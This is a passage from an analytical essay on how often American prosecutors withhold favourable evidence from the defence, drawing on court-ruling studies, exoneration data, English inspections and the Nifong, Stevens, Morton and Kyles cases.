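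The type of impeachment evidence also matters. Undisclosed deals and benefits appeared 15 times in the rulings that found a violation and 20 times in those that found the evidence immaterial. Witnesses' criminal convictions and investigations appeared twice in the first group and 16 times in the second, and neither of the two in the first group was a past conviction. The older studies also suggest that judges give weight to deals. Ridolfi and colleagues found violations in 8 of 101 decisions (8%) involving an incentive or deal and in 3% of the others. Giglio claims also succeeded more often than average in Bibas's sample.

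Garrett and Gershowitz want judges to base these decisions on research into how jurors weigh evidence, which they think shows that impeachment matters a great deal. But the mock-jury experiments on witnesses' deals gave mixed results, so following the research would not necessarily help defendants.

### Evidence that never reaches a ruling

All these studies depend on someone having found the withheld evidence. Ridolfi and colleagues say that nobody can know how often prosecutors violate *Brady*. Their sample also consists almost entirely of defendants who went to trial, while more than 90% of criminal cases end without a trial.

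Some disputes end without a ruling even when the evidence surfaces. A judge may order disclosure before trial, or a prosecutor may drop the charges once the defence learns what is in the file. A prisoner who has served his sentence may not think a claim is worth the trouble. Many of the claims that do reach a judge are guesses by prisoners without lawyers, which lowers the success rate regardless of how prosecutors behave. A 10% success rate therefore does not mean that prosecutors withheld evidence in 10% of cases.

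The number of violations courts find is a poor guide to how often prosecutors withhold favourable evidence. McAward's figures come to about 21 violations a year. If courts find a violation in 44% of the rulings in which they treat withheld evidence as favourable, there would be about 48 such rulings a year. Prosecutors would be withholding favourable evidence about 480 times a year if one nondisclosure in ten led to a ruling, and about 48,000 times if only one in a thousand did. Both rates are invented, and the rulings give no basis for choosing between them.

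The suppressed evidence that comes to light may also differ from the evidence that stays hidden. Witness statements were the largest category in McAward's study, at 27% of the suppressed evidence, and she notes that police typically record them. A new lawyer can find a recorded statement in a file years later, but may find no trace of a detective's unrecorded hint that a witness's own charges will be dropped.

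## What exonerations and file inspections show

Judges rule only on withheld evidence that a defendant has found and complained about. Exonerations can reveal more, because by the time officials clear a convicted person on new evidence of innocence, lawyers have usually spent years going through files that nobody opened during the ordinary appeals. Inspectors in England and Wales examine the files of routine prosecutions whether or not anyone has complained.

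### How old files come open

Two Pennsylvania juries, in 1983 and 1988, convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murdering a friend. He was exonerated in October 2025, after more than 40 years in prison. By then his lawyers had uncovered impeachment evidence against a key witness and mistakes in the state's analysis of the bullet wounds, according to a report excerpted in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). The Registry is a university research project that records every known American exoneration since 1989.

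Prosecutors sometimes reopen cases themselves, and some offices have a conviction integrity unit that reviews claims of wrongful conviction. In July 2026 a judge freed Ronnell Burnett, a Kansas City, Kansas, man convicted in connection with a 2008 murder, after a review of his case found that prosecutors had committed a Brady violation (Hartle 2026, *Judge frees Kansas City, Kansas, man convicted in 2008 murder*).

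The same county had released Olin "Pete" Coones in 2020, after 12 years in prison. Coones had stood trial for the shooting deaths of Kathleen Schroll and her husband. The original medical examiner later testified that the deaths were probably a murder-suicide. A judge threw out the conviction because prosecutors had withheld key evidence, and the district attorney, Mark Dupree, said they had done so knowingly, KCUR (2020) reported. Dupree credited his new integrity unit with finding the evidence that led him not to retry Coones, according to KSHB.

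A review unit can also miss evidence of a violation. Dupree's unit had looked into the convictions of two other men, Warren and Moore, before the full extent of the violation in their case was known. Dupree said other evidence of it emerged through the men's lawyers and in court, according to ArcaMax. All these reviews concerned trials under an earlier district attorney, so Dupree was not exposing his own mistakes.

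### What the courts missed

DNA testing lets researchers check how well courts handled the cases of innocent people who were convicted. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) studied the first 200 people cleared by DNA after conviction, examining the evidence at their trials, the claims they raised afterwards and the rulings on those claims.

Few of the defendants later exonerated by DNA had challenged the facts behind the evidence that convicted them or claimed innocence in court, and judges granted hardly any of those claims. Courts often called the errors harmless. Judges reversed 14% of the convictions before DNA proved the defendants innocent, but Garrett found that rate indistinguishable from the reversal rate for comparable rape and murder convictions, so courts were apparently no better at spotting errors when the defendant was innocent.

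These figures cover all types of claims. Brady claims are harder to raise than most because defendants may not know about the withheld evidence. An innocent man convicted on a mistaken identification, for example, knows that the witness was wrong but may not know that she first picked out someone else.

### The Registry's count of concealed evidence

*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley, Roll and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of official misconduct in exonerations. It covers the first 2,400 exonerations on the Registry, from 1989 to early 2019. Concealment of exculpatory evidence was the most common type of misconduct and contributed to about 1,050 of the convictions (44%). In the study, "exculpatory" means all favourable evidence, including impeachment evidence.

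The researchers also did not assess whether evidence was material. They relied on the discovery and ethics rules that tell prosecutors what to disclose, and said they could not have classified materiality consistently. The 44% therefore measures nondisclosure and will include some evidence that a court would have called immaterial.

*Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (2023), a Florida court filing with the study attached, describes how the Registry codes its cases. One researcher reads the court papers and news reports and interviews lawyers. A second researcher checks the coding, and a faculty editor settles any disagreement. The researchers use only public information, so they will miss evidence that stayed hidden even after the exoneration.

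The table gives the main types of concealed evidence, as a share of all 2,400 exonerations.

| What officials concealed | Share of exonerations |
|---|---|
| A witness's incentive to testify | 21% |
| A witness's inconsistent statements | 14% |
| Another suspect | 12% |
| A forensic test that favoured the defendant | 6% |
| Evidence that no crime took place | 6% |
| A witness's criminal record or history of dishonesty | 4% |
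| An eyewitness's statement that the defendant was not the criminal | 2% |
| Alibi evidence | 1% |

When officials concealed evidence, it included impeachment evidence in 80% of cases and direct evidence of innocence in 63%, with both in about half. In roughly 30% of cases, the concealed evidence could only have discredited a prosecution witness, yet the defendant was innocent. This should trouble judges who reject most claims about impeachment evidence. They may be right about witnesses' old convictions, though, since witnesses' criminal records come well below deals and inconsistent statements in the table.

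Prosecutors concealed evidence in 73% of these cases and police officers in 33%, with some overlap. The researchers blamed the police only if, as far as they knew, the prosecutors were unaware of the evidence. Where nobody recorded what a prosecutor knew, the researchers may have blamed only the police for hiding evidence that both concealed.

In 26% of all exonerations, the concealed evidence concerned other misconduct by officials. An officer who plants drugs on a suspect, for example, also conceals that he did it. The researchers reasonably count both acts, but a disclosure rule can do little about the concealment. Prosecutors cannot hand over what the officer never told them, and an officer willing to plant drugs is unlikely to record doing so. Another 18% of exonerations are closer to what most people imagine a Brady violation to be, in which someone kept a favourable document or statement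 from the defence.

### Differences by crime and race

Officials concealed evidence in 61% of murder exonerations and 27% of those for child sex abuse. As with the court rulings, some of the gap may be because people looked harder for concealed evidence in murder cases.

The racial comparison covers misconduct of all kinds.

| Exonerations | Black exonerees whose cases involved misconduct | White exonerees whose cases involved misconduct |
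|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 57% | 52% |
| Murder | 78% | 64% |
| Murder with a death sentence | 87% | 68% |
| Drug crimes | 47% | 22% |

The overall gap is small, but the gaps within murder and drug cases are large. Much of the difference in murder cases comes from the police. Officers or other officials tampered with witnesses in 42% of Black defendants' murder exonerations and 24% of white defendants', according to later Registry figures that Weinstock Paredes cites. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) calls official misconduct the leading cause of wrongful death sentences.

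Prosecutors committed misconduct in 52% of federal exonerations, compared with 29% of state ones. In federal white-collar exonerations, prosecutors committed misconduct in 65% of cases and police in 9%. Federal prosecutors often lead these investigations themselves, which may explain the low rate of police misconduct but also gives prosecutors control of nearly all the evidence.

### The latest annual figures

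Official misconduct occurred in 70 of the 97 exoneration cases in 2025 (72%), and officials had failed to disclose exculpatory evidence in 55 (57%), according to the Registry's report quoted in *National Registry* (Levy, 2026). The total of 97 was the lowest in any annual report since 2013, but it will rise as researchers learn of more cases. The count for 2024 rose from 147 to 158 over the following year.

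A single scandal can change a year's figures, so the increase from 44% to 57% is not a sign that prosecutors are getting worse. Six of the men exonerated in 2025 had been convicted over the same killing in Chicago in 1987, in cases tainted by one detective and his colleagues. In 2022, 99 of the 105 exonerations for drug crimes came from Cook County, where a police sergeant and his fellow officers had planted drugs and weapons.

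The figures also reflect past practices, because murder exonerations that involve misconduct come an average of 17 years after conviction. Today's practices will not show up properly until the 2040s. Gross and colleagues found good evidence that a few kinds of misconduct, such as violence during interrogations, had declined, but could not tell whether concealment had become more or less common.

### Why 44% of exonerations is not 44% of cases

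Gross and colleagues warned that they measured misconduct in exonerations, not in all cases, as the ABA Journal noted. The two rates could be far apart.

Suppose the state prosecutes 5,000 innocent people and withholds favourable evidence from 5% of them. Withholding it raises the chance of conviction from 20% to 60%. It also raises the chance that a convicted person will later be exonerated, from 2% to 10%, because a lawyer who discovers the hidden evidence has a strong reason to reopen the case.

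| | Evidence withheld | Nothing withheld | Share with evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people prosecuted | 250 | 4,750 | 5% |
| Innocent people convicted | 150 | 950 | 14% |
| People exonerated | 15 | 19 | 44% |

A 5% rate of withheld evidence among prosecutions becomes 44% among exonerations. The rate first rises to 14% because withheld evidence helps convict innocent people, then to 44% because of differences in who gets exonerated.

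The second effect could run the other way. If the state hides the evidence well, the defendant may be less likely to be exonerated than other innocent prisoners. If hiding evidence halved that chance instead of multiplying it by five, a figure of 44% among exonerations would mean that the state had withheld evidence in about 61% of prosecutions of innocent people. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because the great majority of wrongful convictions are never discovered, as Samuel Gross told the UCI School of Social Ecology.

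Even a reliable rate of concealed evidence in innocent defendants' cases would not apply to the guilty, who make up most of those convicted. Prosecutors cannot hide a genuine alibi in a guilty defendant's case, although they may well hide a deal with a witness. Exonerations also overrepresent trials, since about 80% of exonerees had gone to trial, while at least 95% of American convictions follow guilty pleas.

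### Inspecting ordinary files

Official inspectors in England and Wales have several times avoided these problems by choosing files before checking what was in them. Police there must keep all relevant "unused material", meaning whatever they gathered that the prosecution does not rely on as evidence, and list it on a schedule for the prosecutor. The defence is entitled to anything capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting its own, a test that does not require predicting a verdict.

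*Making it Fair* (2017), by the inspectorates of the Crown Prosecution Service (HMCPSI) and the police (HMIC), reported widespread failures in routine cases in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious offences. According to a passage quoted by The Justice Gap, prosecutors did not challenge poor schedules, and their records of how they had reached disclosure decisions fell far below an acceptable standard. Barristers often passed each other material without authorisation at the last minute outside the courtroom, and some prosecutions collapsed.

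A later inspection of 1,290 cases found that the police had fully complied with their disclosure duties in 734 (57%), partly complied in 37% and not complied at all in 6%, according to IBB Law's *CPS Inspector Finds Disclosure Failings in Half of Criminal Cases*. If the cases were a random sample, the margin of error on the 57% would be less than three percentage points. The American data do not allow a calculation like this, because rulings and exonerations come with no count of the cases in which the state disclosed everything.

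Repeated inspections can also show whether practice is changing. The Criminal Bar Association noted that, after the 2017 report, the share of cases in which prosecutors properly reviewed the defence's statement of its case and advised the police on it rose from 41% to 60%. The share in which they told the police about failures they had spotted before charge rose from 6% to only 16%. The chief inspector, Kevin McGinty, said that in 2017 there had seemed to be a "culture of defeated acceptance" among police and prosecutors, many of whom thought the problems would never be solved.

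These figures do not mean that the defence missed favourable evidence in 43% of cases, because an officer who describes an item badly on a schedule has failed in his duty even if the item is useless to the defence. A neat schedule may also leave out a crucial document, and an inspector reading the file might not notice. Inspections are good at measuring whether officials follow the procedure, but less good at finding evidence that someone set out to hide.

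### Whether there is an epidemic

Judge Kozinski wrote in 2013 of an epidemic of Brady violations, meaning that they were common, but exonerations cannot establish that. About 1,050 exoneration cases in 30 years is roughly 35 a year, the same order of magnitude as the 21 a year in McAward's collection of rulings. Both figures are tiny compared with the annual number of felony convictions.

Prosecutors who say violations are rare rely on the same small numbers. WYSU (2023) reported that Ohio appeals judges ordered new trials for four defendants over five years because of such misconduct. WYSU called violations extremely rare, but legal experts told it that the known cases were probably a fraction of the real total. Three of the four cases came from Cuyahoga County, which is not the state's largest, so detection may differ between counties as much as conduct does.

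McAward's view that the numbers do not establish an epidemic is the easiest of the three to defend, but it does not mean that violations are rare. The English inspections give some reason to doubt that they are, because they found routine failures even though the police must list unused material and inspectors check for compliance. Many of those failures were probably harmless, and American offices work under different rules, so the comparison gives more support to a suspicion that minor nondisclosure is common than to Kozinski's claim of an epidemic.

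An American state could estimate, at modest cost, how often favourable evidence fails to reach the defence. Independent lawyers could draw 300 closed felony cases at random and compare the police and prosecution files with what the defence received. If they found no favourable evidence missing, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, at least for evidence that someone had written down and kept. If they found evidence missing in 30 cases, the rate would be around 10%, and they could then assess how much of that evidence was material.

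## Three cases in which the hidden evidence came out

Studies that count rulings or exonerations rarely explain how someone kept a document from the defence. Three well-known prosecutions are documented in much more detail because a court or disciplinary body later investigated the prosecutors in each case and questioned them under oath.

### The Duke lacrosse case

In March 2006, a dancer told police in Durham, North Carolina, that three men had raped her, without condoms, at a party at a house where captains of the Duke University lacrosse team lived. The district attorney, Michael Nifong, was in a hard election campaign and took over the case himself. Detectives warned him that the woman had changed her story several times and that a second dancer disputed her account, but he still told reporters he was convinced a rape had taken place.

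The state laboratory found no semen, blood or saliva on the swabs and clothing from the woman's hospital examination. Nifong's office then sent them to a private company, DNA Security, for more sensitive tests. According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Amended Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order of Discipline*, the company soon found DNA from up to four men on these items, and it did not match any of the players. The company's laboratory director, Brian Meehan, told Nifong this on 10 April. A week later Nifong obtained indictments against two players, Reade Seligmann and Collin Finnerty, and in May he obtained one against a third, David Evans.

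Nifong asked Meehan for a written report of matches between the evidence and samples from known people. Meehan's ten-page report gave results for only three items. Two were fingernails with partial DNA profiles consistent with those of players, and one of the fingernails came from Evans's rubbish bin. The third was a swab with DNA consistent with the woman's boyfriend. Meehan listed the items that carried the unidentified men's DNA but did not mention that he had found it.

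Nifong gave the defence this report on the day he received it. He told one judge that he had turned over everything he had, and another that Meehan had told him nothing beyond what was in the report. The defence lawyers kept asking for the underlying data, and in September Judge Osmond Smith ordered Nifong to produce the laboratory's complete files. The lawyers received 1,844 pages in October. One of them, Brad Bannon, taught himself enough about DNA testing to interpret the results. The defence took 60 to 100 hours to work out that the laboratory had found other men's DNA and left it out of the report.

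At a hearing in December, Meehan testified that he and Nifong had agreed to report only the matches, which he called "an intentional limitation". He said they wanted to protect people's privacy, but the report named all 50 people who had given samples and included DNA profiles for two players not yet charged. Privacy is an even weaker reason for omitting the unidentified men, since the laboratory didn't know their names.

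Nifong admitted discussing all the results with Meehan but denied agreeing to leave any out, and said he had not noticed the omission. He testified that he believed he had given the defence everything (NPR, 2007). The evidence of an agreement came mainly from Meehan. At the disciplinary hearing, the panel's chairman, Lane Williamson, said he was not sure there had been an agreement, according to the John Locke Foundation, a North Carolina think tank. The panel eventually concluded that Nifong had instructed Meehan to prepare a report of positive matches. It had firmer evidence that Nifong lied, because he had known the results since April and had repeatedly told judges otherwise.

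Nifong withdrew from the case in January 2007. The state's attorney general took over, dismissed the charges in April and declared the three players innocent. In June the disciplinary panel decided to disbar him, and the sheriff went to Nifong's home to collect his keys and badge, as The Duke Chronicle's *Nifong resigns, loses law license; sheriff takes badge* (2007) reported. Judge Smith later sentenced Nifong to a day in jail for criminal contempt.

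The players could afford lawyers with time to read the raw data. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, 60 to 100 hours of work would cost $12,000 to $20,000, and a public defender with dozens of other clients could hardly spare the time. The panel worried that people would conclude that only a defendant with an expensive lawyer could find out what a prosecutor was withholding. The judge also helped the players by ordering disclosure of the whole file rather than another summary.

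### The prosecution of Ted Stevens

Ted Stevens, a long-serving Republican senator from Alaska, stood trial in 2008 for failing to report gifts on his Senate disclosure forms. The largest was more than $250,000 worth of work on his Alaska house by VECO, an oil services company run by his friend Bill Allen. Stevens and his wife had paid $160,000 for the renovation, mostly to a firm called Christensen Builders. They testified that they thought this covered VECO's work as well. Stevens asked for a quick trial because he wanted to clear his name before the November election. The jury convicted him about a week before the vote, and he lost his seat.

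The fullest account of what the defence did not know comes from the investigation the trial judge later ordered. In *Report to Hon. Emmet G. Sullivan of Investigation Conducted*, Schuelke and Shields (2012) described "systematic concealment" of favourable evidence, concentrating on statements by three people.

Rocky Williams, the VECO foreman, had supervised the renovation. In several interviews shortly before the trial, he told prosecutors that he passed the builders' bills to Allen and understood that Allen would add VECO's labour before the Stevenses paid. Prosecutors had predicted more than a year earlier that Stevens would argue this in his defence. The only FBI report of these interviews was two sentences long and contained nothing that helped Stevens. The prosecutors then wrote to Stevens's lawyers that Williams did not recall reviewing the builders' invoices. They sent Williams, who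 was ill, home to Alaska on the day of the opening statements, and he never testified. Stevens's lawyers spoke to him by telephone but did not learn what he had said about the bills.

The second set of statements would have damaged Allen, the main prosecution witness. In 2004 a young woman had told an FBI agent that she signed a false affidavit at Allen's request, denying that she and Allen had sex when she was 15. In 2007 she told prosecutors that the affidavit had been her own idea. The prosecutors could have disclosed both accounts and let the defence investigate, but they wrote that the government knew of "no evidence" that Allen had asked her to lie. Schuelke and Shields did not try to determine which account was true. During the trial, the head of the Justice Department's corruption section found the agent's 2004 report and sent it to the defence, but Allen had already finished testifying.

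The third subject was Allen's earlier statements. In 2002 Stevens had written to Allen asking for a bill, and the defence presented this note as proof of his honest intentions. Allen testified that a mutual friend, Bob Persons, had told him to ignore the request because Stevens was "just covering his ass". But when prosecutors asked Allen about the note in April 2008, he had said he did not remember discussing it with Persons. He had also valued VECO's work at about $80,000, less than a third of the figure in the indictment. The FBI agent in charge, Mary Beth Kepner, later explained that she had written no report of that interview because it "did not go well".

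A week before jury selection, Allen told prosecutors for the first time about the conversation with Persons. On cross-examination, he denied that he had told them only recently. Joseph Bottini, the prosecutor who had questioned him, knew this was wrong and did not correct it. Bottini later said he thought Allen was confused.

### An agent's complaint and a judge's investigator

Stevens's lawyers, from the leading Washington firm Williams & Connolly, caught several other failures to disclose during the trial, but they needed help from inside the government to learn about the April interview. In December 2008 Chad Joy, an FBI agent on the case, filed a complaint alleging misconduct by the government's team. Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the Justice Department to give the defence information about the complaint. When it did not, he held two of the prosecutors and another senior department lawyer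 in contempt.

The department then assigned new prosecutors, who read their predecessors' files and found notes of the April interview. They gave the notes to the defence, and in April 2009 the department asked the judge to set aside the verdict and dismiss the case. The new prosecutors had access to the same files as the first team but had no stake in the conviction, so Joy's complaint helped Stevens partly by bringing them in.

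Judge Sullivan granted the request and appointed Henry Schuelke, a Washington lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate the six prosecutors for criminal contempt. Schuelke and his colleague William Shields spent two years on the case and examined more than 128,000 pages. They discovered what Williams had told the prosecutors, which the defence had not learned even after the case collapsed. Judge Sullivan wrote in *In Re Special Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) that some of the misconduct "almost certainly would never have been revealed" without their work. The department had admitted enough to end the case, but it had not uncovered some of the most important evidence.

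Schuelke concluded that Bottini and another Alaska prosecutor, James Goeke, had intentionally withheld Williams's statements and the evidence about the affidavit. He also concluded that Bottini had intentionally failed to correct Allen's false testimony. Four prosecutors and Kepner said they had forgotten the April interview. Schuelke found this hard to believe but could not disprove it. He reached no conclusion about another prosecutor, Nicholas Marsh, who had killed himself during the investigation.

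Lawyers for Bottini and Goeke insisted that the two had made mistakes. GBH's *Report Prosecutors Hid Evidence in Ted Stevens Case* (2012) reported that Bottini's lawyer said Schuelke had no evidence of intent. The lawyers had a reasonable point about the affidavit, since Schuelke accepted that both men had urged their colleagues several times to disclose something about it. The case against the two men over Williams is stronger, because they had heard his account themselves and a colleague had emailed them the same day to explain why it would matter to the defence.

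Schuelke did not recommend contempt charges. Criminal contempt requires wilful disobedience of a clear and specific court order, and Judge Sullivan had never issued one covering all favourable evidence. He considered doing so at a pretrial hearing, but after a prosecutor assured him that the government understood its obligations, he decided not to "write an order that says 'follow the law.'" His later orders covered documents such as the FBI's interview reports, but did not clearly cover prosecutors' handwritten notes or statements that nobody had written up. In March 2012 Schuelke told senators that he would have recommended charges if the judge had issued the broader order, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Special Counsel's Report on the Prosecution of Senator Ted Stevens* (2016).

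The department's internal investigators agreed that Bottini and Goeke had committed misconduct but called it reckless rather than intentional. Officials recommended suspending Bottini for 40 days without pay and Goeke for 15, the Anchorage Daily News (2012) reported. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, voided both suspensions in January 2015, according to NAFUSA's *Stevens AUSA Suspensions Overturned By Merit Systems Protections Board* (2015). The board acted because the department had broken its own disciplinary procedures, and its decision did not clear the two men of withholding evidence.

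Stevens never saw Schuelke's findings. He died in a plane crash in August 2010.

### The investigator's notes in Michael Morton's case

In August 1986, someone beat Christine Morton to death in her bed in Williamson County, Texas. Her husband, Michael, said he had left for work before it happened. The district attorney, Ken Anderson, argued that Michael had killed her. In 1987 a jury convicted Michael, and he received a life sentence.

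The sheriff's office had evidence that pointed to a stranger. In a transcribed conversation, Christine's mother told the investigator, Don Wood, that the couple's three-year-old son, Eric, had described a "monster" attacking his mother and had said the monster was not his father. Police notes also recorded that neighbours had seen a man park a green van near the house and walk into the woods behind it. Morton's trial lawyers received neither the transcript nor these notes.

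Anderson kept the material from the defence partly by choosing which witnesses to call. If an officer testified for the prosecution, the defence could ask for his earlier reports and notes. Wood had led the investigation, but Anderson did not call him. The Texas Tribune's *Amid Contentious Inquiry, Morton Sees "Road to Accountability"* (2013) reported that a lawyer at a later inquiry read out a pretrial argument in which Anderson said he would rather strike his own witness than hand over her notes. According to the Associated Press' *Colleague testifies ex-Texas DA's practice was to keep investigative notes from defense* (2015), a former colleague testified that Anderson had indicated he avoided calling investigating officers for this reason.

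Morton's lawyers asked for favourable evidence, and Judge William Lott agreed to inspect Wood's report privately. *Prosecuting the Prosecutor* (Fisher, 2012) quotes the judge's handwritten note, which refers simply to the "report of officer Don Wood". Anderson later said he understood this to cover only Wood's reports of what Morton himself had said. When another judge opened the sealed file in 2011, it held only a few pages, without the transcript or the notes about the van. A private inspection is meant to spare the defence from relying on the prosecutor, but Judge Lott could review only the pages Anderson gave him.

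Anderson said he could remember almost nothing about the case. A former assistant prosecutor recalled that Anderson had known about the boy's account and had planned to tell the jury that the monster was Morton in a skin-diving suit (*Updated*, from The Texas Tribune (2013)). If her memory was right, Anderson had seen that the account could hurt his case and had prepared an answer to it.

Morton's later lawyers, John Raley of Houston and the Innocence Project, a New York organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, obtained the transcript and notes through a public records request. They also spent years fighting for a DNA test on a bloodstained bandana that Christine's brother had found near the house. A new district attorney opposed the test. In 2011 a laboratory found Christine's blood and the DNA of another man, Mark Norwood, on the bandana. Morton left prison that October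 after nearly 25 years, and a jury later convicted Norwood of the murder. Norwood's DNA also linked him to the killing of another woman in 1988, while Morton was in prison.

The transcript might not have freed Morton without the DNA. A court could have dismissed it as a small child's confused story, repeated by his grandmother. The transcript and the notes about the van together would have made a much stronger claim, since *Kyles* requires judges to consider withheld evidence collectively.

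Anderson had become a judge by the time Morton was released. Morton's lawyers asked for a court of inquiry, a rare Texas proceeding where a judge examines whether someone has broken the law. Anderson denied wrongdoing, and his lawyers said he had given Judge Lott the one report the judge had ordered. In November 2013, a judge found Anderson in contempt for telling the trial court that he had no evidence favourable to Morton. The finding was part of an agreement that ended the criminal and disciplinary cases against him. Anderson accepted ten days in jail, a $500 fine, 500 hours of community service and the loss of his law licence.

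Morton could not afford a senator's lawyers, but persistent lawyers represented him for free. He was also lucky that the real killer left DNA on an item that the authorities kept for 25 years.

### What the cases can and cannot establish

Stevens's case shows that even excellent defence lawyers do not always uncover withheld evidence, and Morton's shows that a judge's private inspection can fail too. The cases also show how a prosecutor can mislead the defence without forging or destroying anything. Nifong handed over a report of selected results, and the prosecutors in Stevens's case relied on an interview report that left out information favourable to him.

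The cases also suggest that a specific court order makes it easier to punish prosecutors. Judges had ordered Nifong to hand over test results and had questioned him directly about what he knew, and he went to jail for a day. Judge Lott had demanded a particular report from Anderson, though they disagreed about how much of it he wanted. Bottini and Goeke were not charged with contempt because Judge Sullivan had issued no order, trusting the prosecution to obey the law. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but Schuelke's explanation of the law makes the pattern plausible.

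Even a detailed case history may not settle whether someone acted deliberately. Schuelke and the Justice Department shared documents and interview transcripts but still disagreed about whether Bottini and Goeke had acted intentionally. This is another reason to be cautious about McAward's figures on bad faith.

None of these cases can show how often prosecutors withhold evidence. They became famous because the facts were extreme and somebody exposed them. They may also be missing from counts based on rulings, since none ended with a court deciding a disputed Brady claim. Nifong's successors dropped the charges, the Justice Department abandoned its case against Stevens, and DNA cleared Morton.

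Schuelke told the senators that he did not believe the Stevens case was representative of federal prosecutions. His opinion deserves some weight because of his long experience as a prosecutor and defence lawyer, but he had not investigated a sample of ordinary cases. Senator John Cornyn doubted that anyone would have investigated similar abuses as thoroughly if the defendant had not been a senator. Schuelke agreed only in part, because he thought Judge Sullivan would have acted the same way for any defendant.

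Two related cases support Cornyn's concern. In 2007, members of the same prosecution team used Allen as their main witness against two Alaska state legislators, Peter Kott and Victor Kohring, and juries convicted both. Prosecutors had not given their lawyers the evidence about the affidavit either. It came out only after the Stevens case collapsed and the government reviewed what it had disclosed. A trial judge ruled that the withheld evidence would not have changed the verdicts, but a federal appeals court disagreed and ordered new trials. If Allen had testified only against Kott and Kohring, both convictions might well have stood.

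## Evidence held by the police and lists of officers with credibility problems

In the Duke and Stevens cases, the prosecutors had heard the favourable evidence themselves. In many other cases, a detective or patrol officer has such evidence and the prosecutor never sees it. The leading decision on evidence held by the police is *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), which arose from a murder outside a New Orleans supermarket.

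### The informant in *Kyles*

In September 1984 a gunman shot 60-year-old Dolores Dye as she loaded her shopping, then drove away in her red Ford. Six witnesses gave the police differing descriptions of the gunman. Two days later a man telephoned to say that he had bought the car from a friend, Curtis Kyles. The caller used several names, but the U.S. Supreme Court called him Beanie when it set out his dealings with the police.

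Beanie told a detective, who was secretly recording him, that he had changed the car's number plates and was afraid of being charged with the murder. He said Kyles had once tried to kill him, and that if the police could "set him up good" they would find the murder weapon. He also suggested that Kyles would put Dye's purse out with the rubbish, and made clear that he expected a reward. He first said he had bought the car on the day of the murder, then said he had bought it the day after.

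Officers repeatedly asked Beanie where the gun was that Sunday, and he visited Kyles's apartment twice that day. Early on Monday, detectives collected the rubbish from outside the building, which contained the purse. They found the gun behind Kyles's stove. One detective later admitted thinking at the time that Beanie might have planted the evidence in the rubbish.

The police had other reasons to look at Beanie. He was five feet five and weighed 159 pounds. The state's best eyewitness had described a man of about that height with a medium build, whereas Kyles was thin and about six feet tall. Beanie was also a suspect in the murder of another older woman, who had been shot in the head during a robbery, and he faced a charge of stealing from the same supermarket.

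Kyles's lawyer argued that Beanie had framed his client, but had none of these statements or records. When he asked for favourable evidence before trial, the prosecution replied that there was none "of any nature". The first jury could not agree on a verdict, but a second convicted Kyles, and he was sentenced to death. Beanie never testified and collected $1,600 in rewards.

Louisiana argued that some of the evidence had not reached the prosecutor until after the trial. The Supreme Court ruled for Kyles by five votes to four, holding that a prosecutor has a duty to learn of any favourable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police. If she doesn't learn of it, the law treats her as if she had, which lawyers call imputed knowledge. The majority reasoned that otherwise the police could decide what a defendant sees by not telling the prosecutor about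 it. It added that prosecutors can set up procedures to make sure the information reaches them.

The prosecutor's ignorance explains only part of the failure to disclose. Between the two trials he interviewed Beanie himself and heard yet another version of the story, and the defence never received his notes.

### Who belongs to the prosecution team

The prosecution team is the group of people whose knowledge counts as the prosecutor's. It always includes the police who investigated the case, and The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, also includes forensic investigators and other experts. For example, California's highest court held the prosecution responsible in *In re Brown* (1998) for a crime laboratory's worksheet, which recorded a positive drug test that would have supported the defence.

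It is less clear whether prosecutors are responsible for evidence held by agencies other than the police. Training materials from the American Inns of Court (2012), an association of lawyers and judges, describe a Virginia burglary case in which the judge treated the Department of Family Services as an extension of the prosecution. The department's records could have helped the defendant get a lighter sentence. But in *United States v. Pelullo* (2005), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors were not responsible for documents held by Labor Department officials who had run a separate civil investigation.

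Prisons hold disciplinary records and other files on inmates who testify. In *United States v. Santiago* (1995), another federal appeals court treated the federal prison service's files as in the government's possession under the discovery rules, because the prosecutor knew about them and could get them. The prosecutor's office and the prison service were both part of the Justice Department. That reasoning would not easily cover a county jail whose staff took no part in the investigation.

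The courts seem to disagree partly because some ask who worked on the case and others ask which files the prosecutor can obtain. The first approach is closer to the wording of *Kyles*, but the second protects defendants better when an agency has useful records but played no role in the investigation.

### From a patrol officer's notebook to the defence

Suppose a neighbour tells a patrol officer at the scene of a burglary that the man she saw running away had a limp. Detectives later arrest someone who walks normally. The neighbour's remark has to pass through several stages before a defence lawyer can use it.

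| Stage | How the remark can be lost |
|---|---|
| The officer hears it | He does not write it down |
| He types his report | He leaves the remark in his notebook |
| A detective assembles the case file | The report stays in another unit's records |
| The police send the file to the prosecutor | They leave the report out |
| One prosecutor hands the case to another | The report goes astray |
| The trial prosecutor reviews the file | She misses the remark or does not see that it helps the defence |
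| She sends material to the defence | She leaves it out or sends it too late |

If each stage works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the remark reaches the defence in only about 70% of cases. At 98%, it reaches the defence in about 87%. These rates are invented, but they show how a lot of evidence can be lost even when each person is fairly careful.

Several earlier cases fit the table. For example, the FBI never wrote a report of an interview in the Stevens case, and the Stoltzfus notes stayed in a neighbouring county.

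*Kyles* makes prosecutors responsible for evidence that never reaches them, but it does not give them a way to find out about it. In about half of the successful claims McAward studied, the evidence never reached the prosecutor.

### Caseloads, training and turnover

Gershowitz (2025), in *Accidental Brady Violations*, used nearly two dozen recent cases to classify the ways prosecutors break the Brady rule by accident. He considers these serious violations of defendants' rights, but thinks condemning intentional misconduct will not prevent them.

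He puts much of the blame on caseloads. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he found prosecutors in Cook County, Illinois, with 300 or more open cases each. A prosecutor with 300 cases who spent a 40-hour week only reading files would have eight minutes for each one. Misdemeanour prosecutors in Fort Worth, Texas, had between 1,200 and 1,500 cases each. *The State (Never) Rests*, an earlier essay by Gershowitz and Killinger, cites standards saying a prosecutor should handle no more than 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. Open cases and yearly cases are different measures, but the Fort Worth figure is high by either.

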